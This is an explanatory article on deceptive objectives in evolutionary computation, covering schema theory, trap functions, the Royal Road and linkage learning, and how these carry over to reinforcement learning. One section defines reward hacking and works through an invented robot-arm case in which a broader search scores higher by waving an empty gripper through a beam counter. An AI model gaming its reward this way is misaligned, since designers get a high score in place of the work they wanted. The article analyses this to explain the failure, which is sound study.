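# Deceptive objectives and stepping stones: what evolutionary computation learned, and what carries over to reinforcement learning

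## Two ways an objective can mislead a search

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science in which programs search for good solutions by trial, selection and variation, a process loosely modeled on biological evolution. The user supplies a score, called the objective, and normally expects that a search that keeps raising the score will get closer to the best solution. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied cases where this expectation fails. They call an objective deceptive when raising the score leads a given search away from the highest-scoring solution. (The term does not refer to AI systems that deceive people.) Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, also works by raising a score, so it can have the same problem.

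### Evolutionary algorithms and their landscapes

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly improves a population of candidate solutions. Suppose the task is to plan a delivery van's route. Each candidate is an order in which to visit the addresses, and the fitness function, which scores candidates, might be the number of deliveries per hour. The algorithm starts with random routes and scores each one. It then selects parents, favoring high scores, and makes new routes from them by mutation (a small random change, such as swapping two addresses) or crossover (combining parts of two parents). The new routes replace some or all of the old ones, and the cycle repeats. The method suits problems where scoring one solution takes little compute but there are far too many solutions to score them all.

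The goal enters this loop only through the fitness function, so the function must both measure what the designer wants and distinguish which poor candidates are better to build on. It can do one well and the other badly. If a factory wants to lower its peak electricity use, the peak itself measures the goal exactly, but two schedules with the same peak get the same score even when one overshoots the acceptable level for ten minutes and the other does so all day. If the designer also counts the number and length of the overshoots, the search can detect improvements before the peak changes, but the program then optimises a score that is no longer quite what the designer wants. The score a program actually optimises, as distinct from what the designer wants, is usually called a proxy objective.

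The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the standard picture of such a search in 1932. In a fitness landscape, every possible solution is a point on a map, similar solutions lie close together, and the height of the ground is the fitness. A local optimum is a hilltop that is not the highest one, so no small change improves the solution, though better solutions exist elsewhere. What counts as a small change depends on the operator, which is the method the algorithm uses to make new solutions. Swapping two addresses gives a route one set of neighbours, and reversing a stretch of it gives another. Jones (1995) argued for a "one-operator, one-landscape" view, in which mutation and crossover each have their own landscape. The same solution can therefore be a local optimum for one operator but not for another.

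A search may have to accept a lower score to get from a local optimum to something better. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate this with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart is the most direct way to try to free them, but it doesn't work. One has to push them together first, which seems to trap them more severely. If the score rose as the fingertips got closer to the open air, pushing would lower it, and a search that kept only improvements would reject this necessary step.

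The push is a stepping stone, an intermediate solution that can lead a search to the goal whether or not it scores well. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), stepping stones often leave the score unchanged or lower it, so search algorithms abandon their most promising candidates. Over time, selection can also fill the whole population with descendants of a few high scorers. If the population loses its variety before the search has found a good solution, this is called premature convergence.

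A search can compare solutions by their behaviour as well as by their score or design. Lehman and Stanley consider a two-legged robot controlled by a neural network. If we record only where the robot ends up, the many networks that bring it to the same place count as one behaviour. A set of measurements used in this way is called a behaviour descriptor, and it can distinguish solutions that have the same score. An objective that rewards distance may favour the robot that gets farthest by falling over, which probably does not lead to walking, whereas a descriptor can record that another robot falls differently. Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that ignores the objective and uses a descriptor to select for behaviour unlike what it has seen before, with the help of an archive of past solutions. Quality-diversity algorithms also use descriptors and archives, but they look for many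 solutions that behave differently and each perform well for their kind.

### The same parts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment step by step. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule by which it chooses actions. The environment answers actions with rewards, which are plain numbers, and the aim is a policy with the highest expected return, the sum of the rewards over an episode (often with less weight on later ones). A common way to improve the policy is a gradient update. In REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods of this kind, the agent runs N episodes and the program then shifts the network's parameters θ in the direction

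∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ R(τᵢ) Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here R(τᵢ) is the return of episode i, and π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy assigns to action aₜ in situation sₜ. The inner sum is the direction that would make that episode's actions more probable, and the return is its weight. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, actions that lead to high returns become more likely and those that lead to low returns become less likely.

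The parts match those of an evolutionary algorithm fairly well. The policy's parameters are the candidate solution, the return is the fitness, the randomness in the agent's choice of actions acts as mutation, and the update acts as selection. The match is closest for evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms for numerical problems. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters. In each round, their program makes N copies of the model, adds random noise εₙ to each copy's parameters, measures each copy's reward Rₙ, and then moves the original model's parameters by α · (1/N) Σ Rₙεₙ, where α sets the step size. Like the REINFORCE update, this is an average of random trials weighted by reward, but the noise is in the parameters rather than the actions. *Policy-based optimization* (2021) goes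 further and treats a policy-gradient method with single-step episodes as an evolution strategy.

A population can keep a low-scoring candidate for a while, but a gradient method that trains a single policy has no other candidates to fall back on. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists provable convergence to a local optimum, for many common kinds of policy, as an advantage of policy-gradient methods, since some rival methods may not converge at all. However, a local optimum may not be the best policy overall. Designers can also introduce deception when the reward for finishing a task comes too rarely to learn from. They add a shaped reward, which is extra reward for apparent progress, and pursuing it can lead the policy to a worse local optimum.

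### A trapped search and an unintended optimum

Murphy's overview distinguishes two problems with rewards. The designer may have specified the reward wrongly, so that an agent that maximises it does something nobody wanted. Or the reward may be correct but hard to optimise, for example because it is zero in almost every situation. A reward like this gives a search no direction, unlike a deceptive reward, which leads it the wrong way, but in both cases the search fails to reach a solution the designer would have welcomed.

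The same division applies to any objective. A search is trapped when the objective's best solution is what the designer wants, but the search stops before reaching it. An unintended optimum is a solution that scores highly on the proxy objective but isn't what the designer wants. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a fault in the objective or its measurement, is one way to reach such a solution.

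An invented example shows both failures in one landscape. A robot arm should put ten balls into a bin. A light beam crosses the bin's mouth, and the score is the number of times something interrupts the beam. Fifteen possible controllers for the arm are arranged in a row so that neighbours differ by one small change.

| Controller | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
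| Score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The row continues after controller 7:

| Controller | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 14 |

Controller 3 bats the balls towards the bin and gets six of them in. Controller 8 grips and lifts each ball, as the designer intended, and gets all ten in. Controller 14 waves the empty gripper through the beam fourteen times.

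A search starts at controller 0. At each step it looks at every controller within a fixed reach and moves to the best one if it scores higher than the current one. With a reach of one, the search climbs to controller 3 and stops at a score of 6, because both neighbours score lower. It stops at the same place with a reach of two or three. With a reach of four, it can jump over the dip from controller 3 to controller 7 and continue to the intended solution, which scores 10. With a reach of six, it leaves the intended solution because controller 14 is within range and scores higher.

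As the search improves, the score rises from 6 to 10 to 14, while the number of balls in the bin goes from 6 to 10 to 0. Someone who watched only the scores would see steady improvement. Better search escaped the trap, but then exposed a fault that had been in the beam counter all along. By the designer's standard, the most powerful search did worse than the most limited one.

The numbers in this example are invented, so they can't show how often this happens in practice. That depends on where the exploits lie and how their scores compare with that of the intended solution. If waving the gripper had scored 6 and been next to the starting point, a broader search would have led the robot away from the exploit and towards the balls. Other features of a search matter besides its breadth. Qiu and colleagues report less reward hacking with their evolution strategy than with reinforcement learning.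 They attribute this to the strategy optimising a whole distribution of solutions, which is harder to hack than a single one. That would make sense for exploits that stop working when a little noise is added to the parameters, but perhaps not for one as robust as waving at a sensor.

### Deception is relative to the search

In the row of controllers, number 3 traps a search with a reach of three but not one with a reach of four, even though the scores are the same. A claim that an objective is deceptive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the search.

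*GA-Easy Does Not Imply Steepest-Ascent Optimizable* (Stewart Wilson, 1991) gives an example with strings of three bits. The best string, 111, scores 3. The string 000 scores 2, strings with two ones score 1, and strings with a single one score 0. Wilson's hill-climber tries every one-bit change and takes the best. From 000, or from any string with a single one, it ends at 000, so it fails from four of the eight possible starting points. A genetic algorithm, the most common type of evolutionary algorithm, draws on many strings at once, and their average scores favour 111. Strings that begin with 1 average 5/4 and strings that begin with 0 average 3/4, and the same holds for the other two positions.

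Wilson then chained copies of the function into longer strings. At 30 bits, about 709 independent hill-climbers would be needed for an even chance that at least one reached the optimum. A genetic algorithm with a population of that size had the optimum in its final generation in all ten runs. It used 21,240 evaluations, compared with roughly 318,600 for the climbers. At 15 bits, with a far smaller population, it succeeded in eight runs of ten. Wilson's explanation is that each climber gets stuck in a different part of the string, and crossover can join the parts that different candidates have right. The comparison favored the genetic algorithm, since Wilson picked a function already known from theory to be easy for genetic algorithms. Other functions have a single peak that a hill-climber reaches easily but still mislead a genetic algorithm. From 1987 on, researchers built functions specifically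 to mislead genetic algorithms, including the so-called trap functions.

Even within one algorithm, whether a problem is deceptive can depend on the operators. In *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg study a problem with two coordinates, x and y, whose best solutions fill a tiny square of side δ. Most of the remaining space scores 3, but candidates with only one coordinate right score 1 or 2. Mutation replaces one coordinate at a time, so it has to pass through these lower-scoring candidates to reach the square. Hutter and Legg call the problem deceptive "with respect to the mutation and crossover operators" that they define. A mutation that redrew both coordinates together would hit the square with probability δ² at each attempt. For δ = 0.01, that is one attempt in ten thousand, which is slow, but nothing would steer the search away from the square.

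Lehman and Stanley attribute deception to the objective. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the desired objective in a reasonable amount of time, and say that for certain objectives deception may be unavoidable "irrespective of the underlying search algorithm". Taken literally, that is too strong, because an exhaustive search eventually finds the solution, as they grant, though only after an enormous amount of computation. The claim is more plausible for methods guided only by the objective. Even simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape local optima, can fail when they are everywhere. Their definition also depends on the searcher, since it refers to a reasonable algorithm and a reasonable amount of time. Novelty search, the remedy they propose, keeps the same goal but changes the search method, which would be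 unlikely to help if deception depended on the objective alone.

An unintended optimum, by contrast, does not depend on the search algorithm. The beam counter gives an empty gripper a score of 14 under any search. A different search changes the odds of finding the controller with this score, but correcting the score requires fixing the counter.

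## Deceptive functions in genetic algorithms, from 1987

The first precise account of deception covered only genetic algorithms and a theory of why they work. In 1987 the engineer David Goldberg used that theory to design a small problem that should mislead a genetic algorithm. His definition is narrower than the one novelty search researchers have used since 2008, because it concerns the average scores of patterns rather than whether a search reaches its goal.

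### Schemata and building blocks

In the simplest genetic algorithm, every candidate is a string of zeros and ones. A schema (plural schemata) is a pattern that fixes some positions and leaves the others open. The schema 1\*0 covers the strings 100 and 110, because the asterisk stands for either bit. The number of fixed positions is the schema's order. A three-bit string matches eight schemata, because each position can be either fixed or open, so scoring the string gives a little evidence about all eight.

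John Holland's schema theorem, from 1975, describes how selection changes the number of strings that match a schema. Suppose that m strings in the current population match schema H, that their average fitness is f(H), and that the average of the whole population is F. If the algorithm picks parents in proportion to their fitness, the expected number of matches in the next generation is

m · f(H) / F

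minus the matches that crossover and mutation destroy. A schema that stayed 10% above the average would multiply about 2.6 times in ten generations.

Crossover destroys some schemata far more often than others. One-point crossover cuts two parents at the same random place and swaps their tails. A 30-bit string can be cut in 29 places. If a schema fixes three neighbouring bits, only two of the cuts separate them. If it fixes bits 1, 11 and 21, 20 of the cuts do. Short schemata of low order are therefore the most likely to survive.

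The building block hypothesis goes further. In the version given in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993), the algorithm first detects which low-order schemata score well, then uses crossover to combine them into longer ones until it settles on the best part of the search space. The schema theorem doesn't imply this. It covers only patterns already in the population and can't predict which new ones will appear (Stillwell, 2001, *Studies in Evolutionary Algorithms*).

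Goldberg used the building-block hypothesis to predict when a genetic algorithm should fail. If the algorithm works by combining the low-order schemata with the best average fitness, it should miss the best string when those schemata don't fit together to form it. Goldberg called such problems deceptive.

### A function that misleads at every order

Two bits are too few for complete deception. Suppose that 11 is the best string but that zeros have the better average at both positions:

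f(00) + f(01) > f(10) + f(11)

f(00) + f(10) > f(01) + f(11)

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives f(00) > f(11), which contradicts the assumption. Goldberg's 1987 "minimal deceptive problem" has two bits, so it misleads at only one of them.

With three bits, complete deception becomes possible. Liepins and Vose (1991), in *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms*, credit Goldberg with the first such function, and Yang, in *Adaptive Group Mutation for Tackling Deception in Genetic Search*, lists its scores:

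| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The best string is 111. To find the average for 0\*\*, we take the four strings that begin with 0, which gives (28 + 26 + 22 + 0) / 4 = 19. The four strings that begin with 1 average (14 + 0 + 0 + 30) / 4 = 11. The other comparisons work in the same way:

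| Fixed positions | All zeros | All ones | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19 | 11 | – |
| Second | 17 | 13 | – |
| Third | 16 | 14 | – |
| First and second | 27 | 15 | 11, 7 |
| First and third | 25 | 15 | 13, 7 |
| Second and third | 21 | 15 | 13, 11 |

Every comparison favours zeros, although 000 is only the second-best string. Liepins and Vose call a function fully deceptive when every comparison of schemata that fix only some of the bits favours the complement (every bit reversed) of the best string.

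Schema averages and local optima are different properties of a function, as comparing Wilson's three-bit function with Goldberg's shows. Steepest ascent, the hill-climbing method that Wilson used, reaches 111 from the same four starting points in both, even though the averages are higher for ones in Wilson's function and for zeros in Goldberg's.

Yang joined ten copies of Goldberg's function into a 30-bit problem and ran a genetic algorithm with a population of 100 for up to 20,000 evaluations. It found the optimum in 31 of 100 runs with a mutation rate of about 0.003 per bit, but in only 5 with a rate of 0.001. Yang then added an operator that looks for positions where at least 85% of the population agree and occasionally flips the bits at all those positions together. This raised the successes to 86 at the higher mutation rate and 81 at the lower. The operator works well because, as Darrell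 Whitley had proved, the misleading solution of a fully deceptive function is always the complement of the best one, so flipping the converged bits can turn one into the other. Few practical problems are likely to have that symmetry, and some constructed ones lack it too. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) describes a six-bit function with two best strings, 000000 and 111111. Its misleading solutions are the 20 strings with three ones, and flipping every bit in one of them gives another.

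Deception of this kind also depends on how the designer encodes the problem. Liepins and Vose give a fully deceptive function whose three-bit version scores 5/6 for a string with no ones, 1/3 for one, 0 for two and 1 for three. They then relabel the strings with a simple rule that leaves 000 unchanged and turns 111 into 001. The eight solutions keep their scores, but now every schema that contains the best string beats its rivals, and the false peak and the true one differ by a single bit. To choose such a rule in advance, however, the designer would already have to know a good deal about where the best solution lies.

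### Trap functions

David Ackley introduced a simpler family, the trap functions, in which the score depends only on u, the number of ones in the string. Yang gives the general form for a string of L bits:

f(u) = (a / z)(z − u) if u ≤ z

f(u) = (b / (L − z))(u − z) if u > z

The score starts at a for a string of zeros, falls to 0 at z ones, and then climbs to b for a string of ones. With L = 5, z = 4, a = 4 and b = 5, this gives the five-bit trap, which scores 5 for five ones and otherwise 4 minus the number of ones:

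| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Strings of this kind | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

This trap is fully deceptive too. Strings with a zero in the first position average 2, and strings with a one there average 1.375. Even with four positions fixed, strings matching 0000\* average 3.5, while those matching 1111\* average 2.5.

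Steepest ascent solves the trap from 6 of the 32 possible starting strings: 11111 and the five strings with four ones. From any other string, it removes ones until it reaches 00000. Ten such blocks in a row make a 50-bit problem whose total score is the sum of the block scores. To solve it, steepest ascent has to start with one of those 6 strings in every block, which has a probability of (6/32)¹⁰, or about 5 in 100 million. It would need nearly 19 million restarts on average.

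The problem is hard because the algorithm isn't given which bits belong to the same block. A program given the blocks could solve it easily by holding the other bits fixed, trying all 32 settings of one block, keeping the best and going on to the next, which takes at most 320 evaluations.

### Are only deceptive problems hard?

By 1991 some researchers believed that deception alone made problems difficult. Das and Whitley (1991) make this claim in their title, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*, and their subtitle, *Global Search by Solving Order-1 Hyperplanes*, indicates the reasoning ("hyperplane" is another word for schema). If the better schema at each single position always contains the best string, a program can find that string by scoring a random sample and choosing, at each position, whichever of 0 or 1 has the higher average score. A problem that defeats this method must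 therefore have a misleading comparison in at least one position.

Yang suggests that most problems involve some deception, since it would be surprising if all low-order building blocks agreed with the higher-order ones. If so, deception is not much help in distinguishing hard problems from easy ones.

Grefenstette (1992), in *Deception Considered Harmful*, objected to relying on static averages like those in the tables above, which count every string that matches a schema equally. A genetic algorithm evaluates only the strings in its current population, and after a few generations of selection these are far from a uniform sample. Grefenstette called the assumption that the algorithm will still converge to the schema with the best static average the "static building block hypothesis", and offered two counterexamples, which Stillwell recounts.

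The first has two variables between 0 and 1, each encoded in ten bits:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 10x₂² if x₂ < 0.995

f(x₁, x₂) = 2(1 − x₁)² + 10x₂² if x₂ ≥ 0.995

The best solution is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, with a score of 12. A standard genetic algorithm finds it easily, even though the function ought to be hard. A larger x₁ is better in 99.5% of the space, so the static averages for the first ten bits all favour ones. But raising x₂ increases the score far more than raising x₁, so the population soon gathers near x₂ = 1, where the second line applies and a small x₁ is better. The averages within the population then favour zeros for those ten bits.

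The second counterexample scores x² for every x except 0, where it scores 2,048. With ten bits there are 1,024 strings, and the string for 0 scores so high that every schema containing it has the best static average. For the first bit, the averages are about 4.1 for a zero and 0.6 for a one. Under the static hypothesis the function should be easy, but genetic algorithms fail on it. A random population of 100 has only about a 9% chance of containing the string for 0, and without it every observed average points towards larger values of x. The sampling method behind Das and Whitley's claim has the same problem, because the averages start to point towards the best string only once the sample includes it, when the search has already found it.

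Grefenstette's objection is convincing about prediction, because static averages can be wrong in either direction. *Potholes on the Royal Road* (Belding, 2001) makes the general point that a schema has no single true fitness, and that the same schema may be a good building block in one population and a bad one in another. But the objection doesn't show that traps are easy. In a random population the observed averages are close to the static ones, and on a chain of traps the first few generations of selection can do lasting damage.

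Forrest and Mitchell objected to the focus on deception alone. They re-examined a family of functions on which Reiko Tanese had tested genetic algorithms, including some that were easy according to theory. The algorithms did poorly on all of them, and plain hill-climbing did better. Forrest and Mitchell concluded that several independent factors make a problem hard, and that a theory of deception alone would miss the others.

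Stillwell gives a more basic reason why scores mislead. Fitness measures how good a solution is, but a genetic algorithm uses it as if it measured how close the solution is to the goal. In one of Stillwell's examples, the first bit of a string determines how the string is scored. If it is 0, the score is 0.9 times the share of ones in the first half of the remaining bits. If it is 1, the score is the square of the share of ones in the second half. Strings that start with 1 can reach a score of 1, while those that start with 0 can reach only 0.9. But in a random population, where about half the bits are ones, strings that start with 0 score about 0.45 and those that start with 1 score about 0.25. Selection therefore removes the strings that start with 1 before any of them has had time to improve.

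Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, turned the relation between quality and closeness into a number. For each string in a sample, let f be its fitness and d the number of bits in which it differs from the nearest best string. The fitness distance correlation is

r = Cov(f, d) / (σ_f σ_d)

where Cov is the covariance and the σ's are standard deviations. If the score simply counts ones, then r = −1, because fitness rises steadily as distance falls. Calculated over all strings, r is −0.43 for Wilson's function, +0.32 for Goldberg's three-bit function and +0.59 for the five-bit trap. A positive value means that better scores tend to lie farther from the goal. Jones and Forrest report that the measure rates some deceptive problems as easy and some non-deceptive ones as difficult, in agreement with how genetic algorithms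 actually perform on them.

The measure is little use for predicting how hard a new problem will be, because it requires knowing the best solution. It also measures distance in bit changes, which suits mutation better than crossover. For example, if fitness falls as a string switches more often between 0 and 1, it may be unrelated to the number of bit changes between the string and the best solution, but an algorithm that uses only single-point crossover can still solve the problem efficiently.

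### The Royal Road

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) built functions to suit the genetic algorithm in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, unlike researchers who built functions to defeat it. If the building block hypothesis is right, the algorithm should excel when good short blocks combine into better long ones, using intermediate combinations as stepping stones. They expected hill-climbers to struggle on such functions because many bits have to be right at once before the score improves.

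The simplest version, R1, divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight bits. Each block that consists entirely of ones adds 8 to the score, and an incomplete block adds nothing, so the maximum is 64. No schema average favours zeros. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, compared a genetic algorithm with three hill-climbers over 200 runs:

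| Method | Average evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill-climber | 6,179 |
| Steepest ascent | Never within 256,000 |
| Next ascent | Never within 256,000 |

The winner is a simple hill climber that flips one random bit at a time and keeps the result if the score is equal or higher. Accepting equal scores is essential because almost every flip in an incomplete block leaves the score unchanged. The climber drifts among strings with equal scores until it happens to complete a block, and it never loses that block afterward. Steepest ascent and next ascent don't drift in this way.

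The genetic algorithm suffered from what Mitchell and colleagues call hitchhiking. When one string completes a block, its descendants spread quickly and carry along whatever 0s the string had elsewhere. Those 0s can displace 1s needed to complete other blocks, reducing variety in the rest of the string.

Mitchell and colleagues also worked out how fast each method could be. The random climber needs about 301 evaluations to complete a single eight-bit block. With eight blocks, it wastes more and more of its flips on blocks that are already complete, and the expected total is

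301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549

which is close to the result of the experiment. They compared this with an idealised genetic algorithm that draws a fresh random string each time, recognises any complete block and stores it. Its expected total is about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 700. It is faster because every new string tests all eight blocks at once. This is the advantage that the hypothesis promises, but the idealised algorithm can only exploit it because someone has told it where the blocks are.

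They then made the task more favourable to the genetic algorithm with a 128-bit version that gave smaller rewards for each level, which reduced hitchhiking. The genetic algorithm reached the third of the four levels about twice as often as the climber and much sooner, but neither method reached the fourth within a million evaluations. Belding instead made the task harder for the climber by adding small dips in the score ("potholes") between levels. The climber failed and the genetic algorithm did well, but when Belding allowed the climber to accept a drop as deep as a pothole, the climber beat the genetic algorithm again.

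These results weaken both the building block hypothesis and the idea that only deception makes problems hard for genetic algorithms. R1 contains no deception, yet the genetic algorithm took ten times as long as a trivial competing algorithm. Using Holland's framework as Goldberg formulated it, *The building block fallacy* argues that such failures follow from schema analysis itself. *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks* (Stephens and Waelbroeck, 1997), a more exact treatment, shows how fit schemata arise from fit smaller ones but finds no general preference for short schemata.

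Despite the Royal Road results, hill-climbing is not a good remedy for traps. On the five-bit trap, the random climber succeeds from 11111 and, one time in five, from a string with four ones. On average it solves 2 blocks in 32, while steepest ascent solves 6.

### Learning which bits belong together

The 320-evaluation solution to the ten traps suggests a different remedy, in which the algorithm learns where the blocks are. Researchers call this linkage learning.

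The messy genetic algorithm was an early attempt to solve deceptive problems. Goldberg, Deb and Korb (1990) report in *An Investigation of Messy Genetic Algorithms* that on March 23, 1989 it solved a 30-bit problem made of ten deceptive three-bit blocks. The problem has 1,024 local optima, only one of which is the global optimum. They write that no genetic algorithm had previously solved a provably difficult problem without being given a good order for the bits.

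In a messy genetic algorithm, every bit carries its own position number, so bits that belong together can sit side by side in a string wherever they are in the solution. A string may omit bits, which are then filled in from a locally optimal solution called the template, or specify a bit twice, in which case the first value counts. The algorithm starts with every possible fragment of k bits and scores each one inside the template. Because a fragment's bits are scored together, a complete block of three ones scores higher than the template, even though one or two of those ones alone would lower the score. After several rounds of selection, the algorithm cuts and splices the surviving fragments into full solutions.

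The weakness is the number of fragments. For a string of l bits there are 2ᵏ ways to fill each choice of k positions, which makes

2ᵏ × l! / (k! (l − k)!)

fragments. That is 32,480 for three-bit blocks in 30 bits, which was manageable. For the ten five-bit traps it would be about 68 million. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that the number of evaluations grows as lᵏ, so with five-bit blocks, doubling the length of the string multiplies the work by 32. That the algorithm finds the best solution with high probability was a conjecture, supported by their experiments.

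The Bayesian optimization algorithm, which Martin Pelikan, Goldberg and Erick Cantú-Paz introduced in 1999, infers the blocks from statistics without listing fragments. In each generation, it selects good strings, builds a Bayesian network (a model of which bits depend on which) from them, and draws new strings from the model instead of using crossover and mutation.

A five-bit trap shows why the dependencies matter. Suppose selection keeps only strings that score at least 3. Seven of the 32 survive: 00000, the five strings with a single one, and 11111. At each position, two of the seven have a one. A model that treats the bits as independent would produce 11111 with probability (2/7)⁵, or about 1 in 525, which is much worse than the 1 in 32 chance from picking strings at random. A model that records how the bits depend on one another can reproduce it one time in seven. Since 11111 scores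 5 and 00000 scores 4, later rounds of selection will favour 11111. In a long string, the other blocks add noise to the total score, so the algorithm needs a larger population to detect the pattern.

Pelikan and colleagues estimated that, when the size of the blocks is fixed, the number of evaluations grows between n^1.55 and n² with the length n of the string. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the evaluations by three or four, compared with 32 for the messy algorithm on five-bit blocks. These figures leave out the computing time needed to build the network. The algorithm also needs some statistical evidence of the blocks to start from. If a block scores well whenever it has an even number of ones, no pair of bits shows any dependence, and a program that adds links one at a time may not add any.

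In a hierarchical trap, each solved block acts as a single symbol at the next level, where the symbols form another trap, and so on to the top. An algorithm can't tell from the lower levels which version of a block the top level will need. Pelikan and Goldberg's hierarchical Bayesian optimization algorithm, from 2001, therefore keeps competing versions by letting a new string replace only a similar one. It also stores the dependencies in a more compact form. In their experiments on hierarchical traps, the number of evaluations grew more slowly than the square of the string length.

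### What runtime theory proves

Experiments can't settle how an algorithm behaves on strings much longer than the ones tested, so runtime theory tries to do this by proving bounds on the expected number of evaluations. Its standard subject is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps one parent, flips each of the n bits with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with the child if the child scores at least as well.

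Once a five-bit trap in a 50-bit string has reached 00000, the algorithm has to flip all five bits in one step, because any smaller change to the block lowers its score. At a mutation rate of 1/50 per bit, the probability of that is (1/50)⁵, or about 1 in 310 million. If one trap covers the whole string, all 50 bits must flip together, which takes about 10⁸⁵ attempts on average. Checking every string would take only about 10¹⁵. The size of the largest block that has to change at once therefore matters far more than the number of blocks.

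Theorists mostly study this effect on jump functions. The score rises with the number of ones until only k zeros remain. It then drops and keeps falling with each additional one, until the string is all ones, which scores highest. To reach that string, the (1+1) algorithm has to flip exactly the k remaining zeros in one step, which takes on the order of nᵏ attempts. With n = 100 and k = 4, that is about 260 million. A mutation rate of k/n, or four flips per step on average, reduces this to about 20 million, but the user would have to know k. In 2017 Benjamin Doerr and colleagues proved that the user can get most of this benefit without knowing k by drawing the mutation rate at random from a distribution that occasionally produces large values.

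Crossover can do much better. Two parents on the edge of the valley, each with four zeros, differ in eight positions if their zeros are all in different places. If the child takes each bit from a random parent, it gets a one in all eight with probability 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256. With k zeros in each parent, the probability is 1/4ᵏ, which doesn't depend on the length of the string. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener proved a speed-up of this kind in 2002, but only for unrealistically low rates of crossover. In 2024 Andre Opris, Johannes Lengler and Dirk Sudholt proved a bound with the same 4ᵏ term for more realistic rates, for a variant of the algorithm with a sufficiently large population. The proof depends on showing that the population stays diverse while it is at the edge of the valley. If all its members have their zeros in the same four places, so does every child of crossover, and only mutation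 can cross the valley.

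## Premature convergence and the effort to keep populations diverse

Ordinary selection removes the diversity that crossover depends on, often within a dozen generations, even on problems where no schema average is misleading. Researchers have tried to slow the loss by changing how candidates compete, which parents the algorithm picks or what it rewards.

### How selection alone removes variety

Chance alone eventually makes a population uniform, an effect biologists call genetic drift. In *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) gave every string the same fitness and switched off mutation and crossover. They used roulette-wheel selection, which draws each parent at random with a probability proportional to its fitness. In any generation, about 37% of the strings leave no copy, and a string that disappears can't come back. A population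 of 100 took 205 generations on average to become 100 copies of one string, and populations of 200 and 400 took 394 and 818.

Differences in fitness greatly speed up the process. The takeover time is the number of generations the best candidate needs to fill the population when only selection acts on it. Goldberg and Deb derived it in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* for several schemes, including binary tournament selection, where the algorithm draws two candidates at random, copies the better one into the next generation and repeats until that generation is full.

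Let Q be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best candidate. A tournament produces such a candidate only if both contestants come from that share, so on average

Q(t + 1) = Q(t)²

If a population of n starts with a single copy of the best candidate, then Q(0) = 1 − 1/n, and after t generations

Q(t) = (1 − 1/n)^(2ᵗ)

Takeover is practically complete when only one other candidate remains, that is, when Q = 1/n. Taking logarithms and using the approximation ln(1 − 1/n) ≈ −1/n gives 2ᵗ ≈ n ln n, and therefore

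t ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln 2

For a population of 250 this is 10.4 generations. The expected number of copies grows as follows:

| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the best | 1 | 4 | 16 | 57 | 160 | 246 | 250 |

Tournament selection depends only on which candidate scores higher, not by how much, so the best candidate can take over the population even if it is only slightly better than the rest. Under roulette-wheel selection, the margin matters. A candidate that scores 1% more than 249 equal rivals would need about 1,100 generations to take over, and random drift would probably decide the outcome before then.

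Under tournament selection, a larger population barely delays takeover. Doubling the population from 250 to 500 adds about one generation, whereas holding tournaments among four candidates instead of two halves the takeover time. Takeover slows down if the worse candidate sometimes wins. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) confirms this in simulations of populations arranged on a grid.

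The calculation assumes that the best candidate survives its first few generations. Rudolph, in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, points out that takeover time loses its meaning when a selection scheme can lose every copy of the best candidate. In the example above, the single best candidate has about a 13% chance of being left out of all of the first 250 tournaments.

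In a real run, mutation and crossover keep producing new strings, so the population becomes similar but not identical. This loss of diversity can be harmful even on an easy problem, such as one where the score is a weighted sum of the bits. Goldberg and Deb explain that selection first settles the bits with large weights, and meanwhile hitchhiking can fix a bit with a small weight at the wrong value, so mutation has to restore the correct one.

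### Changing who competes with whom

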